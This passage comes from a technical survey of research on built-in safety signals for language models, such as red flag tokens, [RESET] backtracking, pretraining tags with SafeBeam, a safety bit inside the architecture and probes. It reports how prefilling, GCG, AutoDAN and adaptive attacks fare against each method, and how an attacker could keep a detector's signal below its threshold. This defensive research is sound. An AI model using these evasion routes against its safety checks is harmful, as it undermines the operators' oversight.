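The number *r* is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. If *W* is a square matrix with 3,072 rows, it has about 9.4 million entries, while *A* and *B* together have about 790,000 at the researchers' width of 128. The change is small enough to store separately, and the company can add it to any model of the same shape.

Xhonneux and colleagues first trained the flag on the original Llama model and saved the change as a LoRA module. They then played the attacker and fine-tuned the original model on about 100 harmful examples. Finally they added the saved module to the damaged model, once or several times over:

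W_final = W + ΔW_attack + n·ΔW_flag

This isn't guaranteed to work, because the module was fitted to weights that have since changed. In the experiment, the restored flag still separated harmful answers from harmless ones fairly well, while a module holding the fixed-position flag performed poorly.

This is probably because the fixed flag can appear only at the position where harmful fine-tuning teaches the model to start complying, while the floating flag can also appear at any later token. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately from others.

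The company could also store adversarial training as a module, and applying it made the damaged model safer. But this module offers only one fixed trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests, or a second if the company applies it twice. With the flag, the company can choose any threshold. Combining the adversarial training module with the flag module gave better results than either alone.

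Most customers of a fine-tuning service are not attackers, so the module also has to preserve the benefits of legitimate fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 24.1% to 61.0%. Adding the flag module afterwards gave a score of 62.2%, and adding it twice gave 59.4%.

Like any such reading, the flag gives no protection once attackers run the model themselves. Xhonneux and colleagues also tested attacks that directly alter the model's internal numbers. They conclude that an attacker with enough access can defeat the method, and that it shouldn't be the only safeguard on a very capable model. They trained everything on a single GPU and expect better tuning of the method's many settings to improve the results. Their experiments used three small models, so they don't show whether the flag works equally well on models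 many times larger.

### Reflection, other languages and a second classifier

Because the flag is part of the model's vocabulary, a later version of the paper combines it with in-context learning, in which a model learns a new behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. With suitable examples, the model starts to reflect after writing the flag. It can then abandon a harmful answer, or continue if it classifies the flag as a false alarm. The later version also reports that the flag carries over to languages absent from its training data.

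Reflection only works if the flag is in the text, so an operator who only monitors the flag's probability wouldn't trigger it. The software would have to insert the flag when its probability passes the threshold, or let the model write it. Reflection also returns the decision to the model, and an attacker who can steer the answer may be able to steer the reflection too.

The workshop version, *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), adds that the flag reduces correlated failures when an operator combines it with a separate classifier, which is useful because two detectors that miss the same attacks are hardly better than one. The paper also notes that the flag makes robustness easier to evaluate, presumably because checking a threshold doesn't require a judge.

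### The [RESET] token, which restarts the answer

The red flag token leaves the harmful answer in place. Five months earlier, in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) had trained models to write a [RESET] token and then start again with a safe answer. Before returning the answer, the software discards everything up to and including [RESET]. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid similar content.

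The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, they used a guard model to find openings of harmful answers that were already recognisably unsafe, then trained the model to follow them with [RESET] and a safe reply. They left the unsafe openings out of the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to write them. In the second stage, they used pairs of answers to train the model to prefer a harmful opening followed by [RESET] and a safe reply over a complete harmful answer, and a safe answer over one that started safely, produced [RESET] and then turned harmful.

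The second stage was essential. Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful test requests after the first stage, but on 49.9% after the second. Its share of unsafe answers was then 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without [RESET]. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%.

Xhonneux and colleagues object that training on such pairs may make the model more likely to start a harmful answer, since the preferred answer can begin with one. The high reset rates are consistent with this. In one example, the model opens with "Sure," before it resets and declines. The rates are also consistent with false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues say the model sometimes resets after a safe opening. On the harmful test requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word that a reset didn't discard. Lowering the reset token's score by 5 removed most of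 this delay with little loss of safety, while lowering it by 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

The researchers then measured attack success with and without [RESET]. The "adaptive" attack is a version of GCG they designed to defeat their own method.

| Attack | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma with [RESET] | Llama, ordinary training | Llama with [RESET] |
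|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

In the prefilling test, the model had to write [RESET] itself after the attacker's opening, and Llama did so 98.9% of the time. The result therefore doesn't depend on reading probabilities over that opening.

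AutoDAN, which evolves long, natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, was the most successful attack. Llama reset in 84.5% of AutoDAN attempts, but 37.0% of attempts still succeeded. At most 15.5% can have succeeded without a reset, so in at least 21.5% of attempts the model must have reset and then written something harmful. Llama detected these attacks more reliably than it recovered from them. Replacing every reset answer with a stock refusal, as Zhang and colleagues suggest in passing, would have cut the success rate by more than half.

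The adaptive attack searches for a string that elicits the harmful answer while keeping [RESET] unlikely at every position. It penalises the probability of [RESET] only above e^(−5) (about 0.007), because below that level the model practically never writes [RESET] when it always picks the most likely token. An operator who compared the probability with a threshold of 0.001, as with the red flag on Llama, might still notice such an attack, but an attacker who knew the threshold could aim below it.

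An attacker who sampled ten answers per request still got at least one unsafe answer from the [RESET] versions of Llama and Gemma on 16% and 39% of requests, respectively. Without [RESET], the figures were 66% and over 80%.

### Removing only the harmful part

Restarting discards a lot of good text when the model has written several pages with only one offensive sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each safety policy its own pair of tokens. The model writes a backtrack token such as [BACKTRACK-toxicity], a copy of the offending passage, a replace token and then a better version. An operator can adjust or switch off each policy separately, as with the category refusal tokens.

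Their test comes closer to showing whether a model detects harm in the answer or in the request. They prefilled 100 answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic, many of them to innocent questions. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases. Qi and colleagues' method, which trains the model to switch from a harmful opening to a refusal, lowered this only to 45%, while backtracking lowered it to 9%. The test examples closely resemble the ones used to train the backtracking model, which probably makes it look better than it is. On 300 prefilled requests from another benchmark, HEx-PHI, backtracking still lowered the rate from 61.0% to 5.7%.

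*BSAFE* also uses its tokens to protect a model during fine-tuning, whereas the red flag module repairs the model afterwards. At each token of the customer's data, the service checks how likely the original model is to backtrack. If the backtracking tokens have a combined probability above 0.01, training preserves the model's tendency to backtrack there and ignores the customer's text. Elsewhere, training proceeds as usual. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful examples and attacked it with prefilling. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 7.7%, compared with 80.3% for a defence that protects only the first few tokens of each answer. Without prefilling, the two rates were close, at 3.3% and 5.3%.

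Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, report that a model trained on data made the *BSAFE* way won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary chat model, with another model as judge. The earlier tests had missed this loss of quality because they measured mathematics, where the scores hardly changed. When the researchers made new training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers, the share of wins rose back to 49.4%. The red flag's benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions, so they could miss a similar loss of quality in conversation.

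They also simplified the signal to a category token followed by a number, such as "backtrack by 12 tokens". The software holds a few tokens in a buffer before sending them to the user, so that it has time to delete the number specified. They then trained the model further with rewards based on a critic, another language model that checks each answer for violations. A safe answer earned +1, whether the model wrote it directly or repaired it, and a violation that the model left in place earned −1. Backtracking without cause earned −0.5, and a failed repair earned −0.2.

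Across five Gemma and Llama models, this method reduced the rate of harmful answers to a set of directly harmful requests from 24–28% to 1–2%. When an attacker planted harmful text in the middle of an answer, the attack succeeded 3–7% of the time, compared with 68–81% for ordinary chat models. A version of GCG designed to also suppress the backtracking tokens succeeded less than 5% of the time, no better than standard GCG.

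Sel and colleagues then blocked the tokens to see how much of the gain came from using them. On the directly harmful requests, attack success rose from 1% to 18% when the model could not backtrack at all, and from 1% to 7% when it could not backtrack in the middle of an answer. A signal allowed only at the start or end of an answer would therefore have missed some of the harm, even without prefilling.

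## A harmfulness tag learned during pretraining

Developers add the refusal, red flag and backtracking tokens after a model has learned to write from an enormous amount of text, some of it harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) added a token much earlier, in the pretraining data, which is the mostly web-based text from which a model first learns to predict words. Unsafe passages carried a special tag reading "potentially unsafe content", and the model learned to predict the tag along with the rest of the text. The tag's probability can then be used to estimate how harmful any text is, whoever wrote it.

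### Tagging the training text

To find unsafe text, the researchers first had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe, such as hate speech or violent threats). A mid-sized language model and a small classifier trained on such ratings then scored the full collection, and each text received the higher of its two scores. Taking the higher score catches more unsafe text but also mislabels more safe text. Mild profanity scores 1 and amateur financial advice scores 2, so if every score above 0 counted as unsafe, as in the researchers' filtering experiment, the tag covers much more than dangerous instructions.

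The software inserts the tag only in unsafe text, before each word with a probability of 5%. An unsafe page of 400 words therefore gets about 20 tags at random places.

The team also changed the data in other ways that matter for interpreting the results. They had a language model rewrite harmful pages as lessons or conversations that explain the danger. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

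Adding a token to a finished model requires preserving the model's existing behavior, and the red flag token, for example, needs two extra losses to do this. A tag in the pretraining data needs no extra losses because the model learns the tag and the language together through ordinary next-word prediction. The model also sees the tag in all kinds of writing, whereas the red flag token was trained only on answers to requests. When the researchers later trained the model to hold conversations, they included a small share of tagged answers so that the tag would keep its meaning in conversation.

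The insertion rule determines what the tag's probability means. After any ordinary word, a model that had learned the training data perfectly would give

p(tag | text so far) = 0.05 × P(unsafe | text so far)

The reading would therefore never exceed 5%, even for text that is certainly unsafe.

The absence of tags is also evidence that a passage is safe. An unsafe passage has only a 0.95^100 chance, about 0.6%, of going 100 words without a tag. Suppose the content of a passage alone makes it 99% likely to be unsafe. After 100 words without a tag, the perfect model would lower that to about 37%, and the tag's probability would fall from almost 5% to under 2%. A chat answer normally contains no tags, so a fixed threshold like the red flag's could become less sensitive as the answer gets longer. Real models only approximate this calculation, and the effect could be much smaller.

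### Safe Beam Search

Instead of comparing the tag's probability with a threshold, Maini and colleagues use it to choose between possible continuations. Their method builds on beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends them in parallel, retaining the likeliest. Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, adds a filter. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It extends each of the *k* partial answers with each of its *N* likeliest next tokens.
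2. It runs the model on every extended version and reads the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. It keeps the *k* likeliest of the remaining versions and starts again.

Suppose a user asks how to get even with a neighbour, and the software keeps two partial answers, "You could" and "Start by". It extends each with its two most likely next words, which gives four candidates. The probabilities here are invented.

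| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You could poison | 0.30 | 0.040 | discarded |
| Start by cutting | 0.25 | 0.020 | discarded |
| You could talk | 0.20 | 0.002 | kept |
| Start by writing | 0.12 | 0.001 | kept |

Ordinary beam search would keep the two most likely candidates, "You could poison" and "Start by cutting". SafeBeam discards both and extends the other two. In this example, only two candidates pass the filter, which is exactly as many as SafeBeam needs. With three or more extensions of each partial answer, more would pass, and SafeBeam would keep the two with the most probable text.

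Ranking the candidates largely avoids the problem of missing tags. All the candidates at a given step are equally long, so the missing tags lower their readings without changing the order. But the search always keeps two of the four candidates and discards the other two, even if all four are harmful or all four are harmless. SafeBeam can steer towards a refusal only if the beginning of a refusal is among the likely continuations.

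The search also takes more computation than ordinary sampling. With ten partial answers and five extensions of each, the model has to process 50 candidates for every token of the final answer, instead of one.

### Attack success with and without the search

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and tested them at three stages. Right after pretraining, a model can't yet follow instructions, so they rewrote harmful requests as openings of texts for it to continue. After instruction tuning, which included some refusal training for every model, they used harmful requests from four standard collections, including HarmBench. They then trained the models on the school math problems in GSM8K and repeated the test. The attack success rates were as follows.

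| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The last row is more informative than the middle row, where ordinary refusal training is enough to stop almost all of these plain requests. After harmless training on mathematics, the standard model complied with more than a third of the harmful requests, while SafeBeam could still use the tag to cut the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate by almost two thirds. A company that lets customers fine-tune such a model could therefore keep using SafeBeam. But someone who downloads the weights can sample without SafeBeam, which brings the rate back to 23.0%.

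The tag's contribution is harder to isolate. The same 23.0% appears in a separate experiment as the result of the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral lessons, with no mention of the tag. The drop from 23.0% to 8.3% is therefore the best estimate of the combined effect of the tag and the search. Some of that drop might come from beam search itself, which produces different text from sampling even without a safety filter, and the researchers don't report a test of ordinary beam search.

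The same experiment gives a reason for tagging unsafe text instead of deleting it. Training only on text with a score of 0 raised the attack success rate measured after the mathematics training from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, and also adding refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%. The researchers suggest that a model never shown unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

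They also compared insertion rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and attack success was lowest at 5%. They mention testing different placements too, but their ablations vary only the rate, so it is unclear whether random positions work better than, say, one tag at the start of each unsafe passage.

Another comparison tests whether the tag has to be in the pretraining data. After the mathematics training, attack success was about 8% for the model that had learned the tag in pretraining and about 30% for one that had learned it only in instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that tokens added late are brittle. They may well be right, but the second model's pretraining also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Those changes alone lowered attack success by almost 16 points in the earlier experiment, so their absence could explain much of the 22-point gap. The conclusion also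 may not apply to the red flag token, which is trained with different losses and which a company can add again after a customer's fine-tuning.

The changes to the data had little effect on general ability. The safety-pretrained model averaged 42.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for a model trained on the raw data. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, it was at least as helpful as the standard model. Neither comparison included SafeBeam, which seems more likely than the data changes to cause over-refusal.

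### When the tags should start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model and data to study timing. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The tags and other changes began at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model trained only on safe text. Each run took six to seven days on 32 H100 GPUs, whereas the red flag experiments needed only one GPU. Developers are therefore unlikely to repeat pretraining just to adjust a tag.

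The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% was safest before and after instruction tuning, and starting at about 20% was safest after the mathematics training. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language before training on safety data, but that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and unsafe text, and that longer training makes this link more reliable.

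The pattern changed under GCG, the attack that searches for a string to add to a request. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted it much better than the model that started at 0% when they used SafeBeam, but the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling. The attack searched only for a string that would make the answer begin with "Sure", so an attacker who also tried to keep the tag's probability low might do better, as with the red flag.

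The researchers then fitted linear probes to the same models to see whether early tagging also makes harmful text easier to recognise in the hidden states. Each probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state of a web text's last token. They trained it on 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, with labels based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and averaged the results over five runs.

Probes had the highest AUROC on models that had seen tags from the start, and a lower AUROC on models that started later. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly. But the differences were small even with tags. Across all starting points, the AUROC at the final layer was about 0.785 to 0.815 before instruction tuning and about 0.79 to 0.825 after it. It was lower in earlier layers, at roughly 0.60 to 0.70 in the first layer and 0.66 to 0.71 in the middle one.

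An AUROC of about 0.8 is far too low for a busy service to use the probe as an alarm. The probe may look worse than it is, because the rating scale counts many mild things as unsafe and the ratings contain errors. The texts were web pages, so the result also doesn't show how well a probe would recognise harmful requests or answers.

The effect of timing could also be due to the amount of tagged and rewritten text, since models that start earlier see more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more of this text didn't consistently make the models safer. That is a good reply for attack success, where the middle starting points often did best. It doesn't work for the probes, because their AUROC rose steadily with earlier starts, as one would expect if the amount of tagged text were the cause.

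Early tagging modestly increased over-refusal, and only with SafeBeam. On harmless instructions from Alpaca, models whose tagging started earlier complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam they refused somewhat more often, though more of the answers they did give were helpful. The team separately counted cases where the model wrote the tag itself and the software stopped the answer. A service could replace such an answer with a standard refusal, which would let SafeBeam stop an answer, something its ranking alone cannot do. Most Alpaca instructions are clearly harmless, so a set with more borderline instructions, such as XSTest, would probably show more over-refusal.

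### Prefilling

Neither study tested prefilling. The closest test is the one right after pretraining, in which the model continues the beginning of a harmful text. SafeBeam lowered attack success in that test from 28.8% to 11.6%. But the model had seen refusals only in its pretraining data and had not been instruction-tuned, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker writes the start of a chat model's answer. The GCG attack is also meant to produce an answer that begins with "Sure", but the model has to write that word itself.

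The tag should have an advantage against prefilling because it appeared at random places in the training text, so the model learned to predict it in the middle of a passage, even one that someone else wrote. A company could read the tag's probability after the attacker's opening. SafeBeam might be less effective, since every candidate begins with the same harmful opening and the search can choose only among likely continuations. If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, few of those continuations will be refusals.

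*Beyond Safe Data* trains the model to assess earlier text more explicitly. The method inserts short safety reflections between sentences at regular intervals in the pretraining text, so that the model learns to judge the preceding passage as part of ordinary writing. Because the reflections come regularly, the model would have an occasion to judge an attacker's opening soon after it ends. In experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, this made the models more accurate at classifying text as safe or unsafe. It also substantially reduced the success of attacks made while the model is running or through fine-tuning.

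## A safety bit built into the model's architecture

The refusal token, the red flag and the pretraining tag are all vocabulary entries, so the model signals through the same stream of text that an attacker can write into. A developer can instead put the signal between two layers of the network, where it never appears as text. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, by inserting a module halfway up its layers that computes a short binary code. One bit of the code, *s*, records whether the request counts as safe. The model should help if *s* = 1 and refuse if *s* = 0. An operator can read the bit before the model writes anything, or set it by hand.

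*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) introduced the idea of putting a code in the middle of the model. An ordinary language model trained on film reviews will write both positive and negative ones, but no separate step fixes which kind before the writing starts. Fleuret added a random code that can settle such a choice early. He chose the middle without comparing other depths, reasoning that a lower position would leave the encoder that produces the code with little capacity and a higher one would leave the model few layers in which to use it. Fleuret's code has no assigned meaning, but Feng and colleagues added one bit whose meaning they set with labels.

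### From the request to the bit and back

The lower layers process the request as usual and produce a hidden state for each token. An encoder, which is one extra attention block, then combines these states. Attention is the operation that lets one position draw on others, and in a chat model it normally reaches only backwards. The encoder's attention reaches in both directions, so its output at every position can depend on the whole request. A linear layer turns each output into 1 + H scores. The first, z_0, is the safety logit, and the rule is

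s = 1 if z_0 > 0, otherwise s = 0

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so this is a linear probe on the encoder's output with a threshold of 0.5.

Each position has its own logit, but the model needs a single safety classification. Feng and colleagues tried both using the logit at the token that ends the user's turn and averaging the logits over the whole prompt, and the two methods gave nearly the same results. The software then copies the classification to every position, including those in the answer that the model has yet to generate.

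The other H scores yield H further bits, which together pick one of 2^H codes. A second linear layer turns *s* and this code into a vector *r* as wide as a hidden state. A new attention block passes the result to the upper layers. Its queries come from the lower layers' hidden states *h*, and its keys and values come from *r*:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q = hW_Q, K = rW_K and V = rW_V

Each position compares its query with all the keys to get weights that sum to 1, then uses those weights to average the values. Since *s* is the same everywhere, it shifts all the keys equally, which leaves the weights unchanged, and it adds the same vector to every value. By these equations, switching the bit from 0 to 1 adds one fixed vector to the block's attention output at every position. This vector is very similar to the refusal directions that researchers find in finished models, which Feng and colleagues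 contrast with their own method. The main difference is that Feng and colleagues train the direction on purpose and attach a switch to it.

The paper describes the remaining bits as carrying the content of the request, which seems doubtful because the software draws them at random, both while training the upper layers and in use. With *s* held at 1 and ten different random codes, the model gave nine different answers to a request for health tips, but the same answer every time to a question about the capital of France. The random bits therefore only vary the wording, and information about France must reach the upper layers by another route, presumably through the hidden states that supply the queries.

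### Two stages of training

The first stage teaches the encoder to classify requests. Feng and colleagues used 36,000 prompts without answers. Half were ordinary instructions from Alpaca-GPT4, labelled safe (y = 1). The other half came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and had drawn at least one unsafe response from a model (y = 0). The original model stays frozen while the encoder and its linear layer minimise

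L_1 = −(1/T) Σ_t [y log σ(z_0,t) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z_0,t))] + L_KL

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the prompt and σ is the sigmoid. The first part is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, averaged over all positions. The second part pushes the probabilities of the other bits towards one half. At the end of this stage, an operator can read the bit, but it doesn't affect the answer.

The second stage connects it. The researchers took 9,000 prompts from Alpaca-GPT4 and used each one twice, once with a helpful answer and s = 1, and once with s = 0 and one of twelve stock refusals. For example, a question about the benefits of data visualisation tools comes with a proper answer in one copy and with "This is something I cannot assist with" in the other. The software sets the bit to the matching value *s\** and ignores the encoder. Training then minimises

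L_2 = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1), s\*)

This adjusts the new attention block, the layer that produces *r*, and the upper layers, which change only through LoRA.

If the refusals had all followed harmful prompts, the upper layers could have chosen the answer from the prompt alone, and training would have done little to make them use the bit. Instead, each prompt appears twice, once with each answer. A model that ignored the bit could do no better than split its probability evenly between helping and refusing, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the average loss per example. Because the other bits are random, the model can avoid this added loss only by following *s*.

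Developers can also switch a model's safety behavior with plain text. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) pairs each prompt with three answers, one for each of three secret strings in the developer's instructions. The strings only steer the model, so a service still needs a classifier to choose which one to insert, whereas Safe Transformer has a classifier built in.

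The second stage contains no deliberately harmful prompts, so it only teaches the model to refuse on command, and the encoder alone determines when the model should refuse.

### Near-perfect on one test and mostly wrong on another

On held-out prompts from the first stage's two datasets, the encoder separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. The logit at the end of the user's turn averaged 17.0 for safe prompts and −14.3 for unsafe ones. A logit of −14.3 corresponds to an estimated probability of less than one in a million that the prompt is safe.

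The results on XSTest were very different. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each version answered and the share of its harmful prompts that each refused. The last column gives the average attack success rate on three other sets of harmful questions.

| Version | Harmless answered | Harmful refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% | 24.1% |
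| Original, fine-tuned on the helpful answers | 84.8% | 55.0% | 16.6% |
| Safe Transformer, bit set by the encoder | 32.8% | 99.5% | 2.2% |
| Safe Transformer, bit held at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% | – |
| Safe Transformer, bit held at 0 | 0.0% | 100% | – |

When the encoder set the bit, the model refused all but one of the 200 harmful prompts, but it also refused about two thirds of the harmless ones, including "How can I kill a Python process?" The last two rows show that the encoder caused most of these mistaken refusals. With the bit held at 1, the model failed to answer only 4.8% of the harmless prompts, so the encoder must have set the wrong bit for at least 62% of them.

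Feng and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data, which is very plausible given how they built the first stage. The safe and unsafe prompts came from different collections, so the encoder could score well by learning which collection a prompt resembled. Ordinary instructions, for example, rarely mention killing anything. The held-out prompts had the same flaw, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

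The attack success rate of 0 to 0.7% in the paper's abstract is correct for only two of the three question sets, DangerousQA and CatQA. On AdversarialQA, the rate was 0 to 3.8% for plain questions and for two templates that try to draw out harmful content through chains of reasoning. When the attack appended a suffix to the question, the rate rose to between 18.6% and 20.4%, compared with 5.8% for the fine-tuned comparison model. The suffix seems to have moved the safety logit. The three sets contain no harmless questions, so they can't be used to measure over-refusal.

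All the attacks tested were fixed templates. An attacker with the weights could search for a string that pushes the logit above zero, much as GCG searches for one that makes "Sure" likely. If the search succeeded, the model would behave roughly like the original, because the second stage never taught it to comply with harmful requests. That offers some protection, but the original refused only 42% of XSTest's harmful prompts.

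### A readable verdict can still be wrong

Feng and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training leaves people unable to tell why a model refused. The bit improves on this because, when the model refuses the Python question, an operator can see that s = 0, set it to 1 and get an answer. The bit also has a demonstrated effect on the model's behaviour, which a probe's score may lack.

But the bit doesn't explain why the encoder chose 0, and the encoder is a neural network as opaque as the rest of the model. Being able to correct a verdict also doesn't help much unless someone knows which verdicts are wrong. A service with a better classifier could use it to set the bit, but it could also put that classifier in front of an ordinary model and send a stock refusal.

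The two values also differ in how well they predict refusal. In these tests, the model always refused when s = 0, but it could still refuse when s = 1, because that value left the original model's own refusals in place. The bit is therefore a reading of harmfulness that can force a refusal, but it doesn't identify every refusal.

Reducing the logit to a bit also discards the encoder's confidence. An operator could lower the threshold so that only strongly negative logits count as unsafe, which might keep some of the harmless prompts from being marked unsafe. The held-out set doesn't help in choosing the new threshold, because almost any value between the two groups would separate them equally well.

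The model also loses some ability with the module. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 36.1% to 24.0%. Feng and colleagues partly attribute this to the lack of mathematics in the training data, but the comparison model learned from the same helpful answers and still scored 33.6%, so most of the drop probably comes from the new module or the refusal training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 46.2% to 41.7%.

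They tested only this one small model, but built-in safety components can also run in larger ones. *Safin-1* (2026) added a learned "Safety State" that cut average jailbreak success by 52.3% in a 35-billion-parameter model, and *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, 2026) keeps it as a memory the model can use at every token.

Feng and colleagues object that SafeSwitch routes requests using a separate probe, which leaves the safety judgement outside the model, where an attacker could remove it. But holding the bit at 1 is hardly more difficult than removing the probe, and anyone who runs Safe Transformer can do it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest controlling access to the bit.

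### What prefilling can and cannot change

Feng and colleagues didn't test prefilling, but if the software computes the bit from the request alone before adding the attacker's opening, the opening can't change the bit. As with the refuse token, a service could then refuse before the model processes the opening.

The order of these steps matters because the encoder attends in both directions. Kwon (2026) notes in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that a prefilled opening can't alter an ordinary model's hidden state at the last prompt token, but Safe Transformer's encoder lacks this guarantee. If the software ran it on the request and the opening together, the opening could change the logit at every position, even those in the request. The opening's own logits could also raise the average. If a request has 20 tokens with logits of −14 and the attacker adds 30 tokens with logits of +17, the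 average is +4.6 and the bit comes out as 1. The encoder was also trained only on prompts, so there is no reason to trust its output on part of an answer.

The attacker's opening still influences the text even when the bit is correct. The upper layers would receive s = 0 at every position, which should help more than a refusal token that appears only once. But, as with the refusal token, training never paired s = 0 with an answer that began "Sure, here is" and then stopped. The bit would favor refusal while the opening favored compliance, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. In Kwon's experiment on an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding a harmfulness direction back at the answer positions restored refusal for 48% of prefilled harmful requests, compared with 14% for random directions, which suggests that this kind of signal can partly work. Safe Transformer might do better,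 since its upper layers were trained to follow the bit.

A harmless request with a harmful opening would get past the bit, as it can get past the refuse token, because the encoder would correctly give s = 1 and the software would keep it at that value. The same applies when an answer drifts into harm without an attacker's help.

### A classification token that updates during the answer

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, had already given the model a built-in safety judgment that can change as it generates its answer. They put a special [CLS] token at the start of the input, as in BERT, an older model for classifying text. A small classifier uses this token's hidden state to classify the text as benign or malicious.

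A token in first position normally has no earlier tokens to attend to, so Li and Kim changed the attention rules to let [CLS] attend to the tokens after it. The request's tokens can't attend to [CLS], but the answer's tokens can, so the safety classification also directly influences the answer. The classification loss has a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.1, to keep it from disrupting the model's language.

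While the model writes, the software recomputes [CLS] at selected steps. If the request looked benign, the token now draws only on the latest ten tokens of the answer. After three "malicious" classifications in a row, the software inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and lets the model continue. If the request looked malicious, the software inserts these words immediately. Choosing the steps carefully keeps the extra tokens below a fifth of the number generated.

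Li and Kim did test prefilling. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, starting the response with "Sure, here is" succeeded 92.7% of the time against a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the same data without [CLS], 39.6% against Meta's own chat version and 0.4% against the model with [CLS]. When they prefilled 5 to 40 tokens of actual harmful answers, the success rate against the model with [CLS] stayed between 0.9% and 2.7%. The corresponding range was 2.8% to 4.5% for Qi and colleagues' method, which trains the model on responses that open harmfully and then turn into refusals, but the two teams judged harm differently.

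These requests were openly harmful, so [CLS] could often have caught them from the request alone. DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in nested stories, is a better test of the later checks. Under this attack, the classifier's probability that the text was safe stayed near 0.5. Flagging anything below 0.5 limited the attack's success rate to 6% and caught it after about 13 tokens on average. Flagging only text below 0.1 let 66% of attempts succeed, and detection took about 221 tokens. Extending the window from the ten most recent tokens to twenty also raised the success rate, from 6% to 16%, perhaps because older harmless text diluted the signal.

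The token had little effect on general ability. When Li and Kim added it to Mistral 7B, the GSM8K score rose from 41.1% to 41.8% and the MMLU score fell from 59.1% to 58.2%. These benchmarks would not detect the kind of over-refusal that XSTest revealed in Safe Transformer, since math problems rarely sound dangerous.

Leaving [CLS] out of the input disables the checks, much like holding Safe Transformer's bit at 1. Without [CLS] in the input, Li and Kim's Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.15% of plain AdvBench requests, the same rate as the model trained without the token.

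## Probes on the last token of the prompt

Safe Transformer needs a new module and retrained upper layers before its safety bit works. A probe can make a similar decision without changing the model. Probes usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. This is the first position whose hidden state can reflect the whole request, and prefilling the start of the response can't change it.

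A probe on the last token of the prompt assumes that whatever makes a request harmful can still be read from the activation vector at that token. This assumption usually holds for plain requests but often fails for disguised ones.

### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, combine probes with a component that writes refusals and runs only when the probes predict harm. They reason that a harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies with it. They therefore train one probe for each condition and multiply the results:

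p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

Suppose a plain request for a bomb recipe gets 0.95 for harmfulness and 0.10 for compliance (invented numbers). The product is 0.095, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so SafeSwitch does nothing and the model refuses by itself. If a jailbreak raises compliance to 0.90 and leaves harmfulness at 0.95, the product is 0.855 and SafeSwitch steps in.

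Each probe is a small network with two layers, so it isn't strictly linear:

p = softmax(W_2 · ReLU(W_1·h + b_1) + b_2)

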